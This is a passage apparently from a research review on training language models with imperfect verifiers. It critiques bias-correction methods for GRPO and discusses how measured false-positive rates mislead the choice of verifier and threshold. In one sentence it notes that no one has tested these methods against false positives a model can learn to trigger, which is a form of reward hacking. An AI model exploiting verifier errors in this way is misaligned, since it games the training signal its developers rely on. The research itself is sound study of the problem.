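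El Mansouri and colleagues recognise that the correction cancels in ordinary GRPO, so they also divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without verifier errors. The full method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. Correcting the rewards alone lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8% with the first model and raised it from 72.4% to 73.1% with the second. They interpret the fall as evidence that both parts of the method are necessary. But correcting the rewards alone gives almost the same update mathematically as ordinary GRPO, so the fall of 3.7 points more likely reflects variation between training runs, and it is larger than either of the full method's gains. The full method also did better in an experiment with simulated errors, so it may have a real but modest effect.

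Estimating the standard deviation also makes the training update depend on the error rates again. If the verifier accepts one of eight outputs, the method gives that output an advantage of 2.6 with the running verifier's true rates and 3.0 with its apparent rates. If it accepts one of 64, the apparent rates give a negative variance estimate, which the method replaces with a small positive constant. This can make the advantages very large.

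Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The backward correction uses both error rates to remove the bias from the reward. The forward correction reweights the update and needs only the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects. A small language model estimates that share during training by re-checking some of the rule-based verifier's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that these corrections are applied after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

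In an experiment where the verifier wrongly rejected outputs in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when they supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these methods against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

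### Choosing a verifier and its threshold

A wrong false-positive rate usually causes more harm before training, when the developer is choosing a verifier. A developer with a limit of 2% would reject the verifier in the running example because its apparent rate is 3.8%. Ranking verifiers by their apparent rates can also put a worse one first.

Setting a threshold by the measured false-positive rate can also make a good verifier worse. Suppose a developer raises the acceptance threshold on a judge's score until the measured false-positive rate is at most 2%. In the running audit, with independent errors, a judge that never accepts an incorrect output still has a measured rate of 2.97% times its recall, because some gold labels are wrong. The developer would have to raise the threshold until recall fell to 67%. Training would then use a verifier that rejects a third of correct outputs, and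 group normalisation could not restore those rewards.
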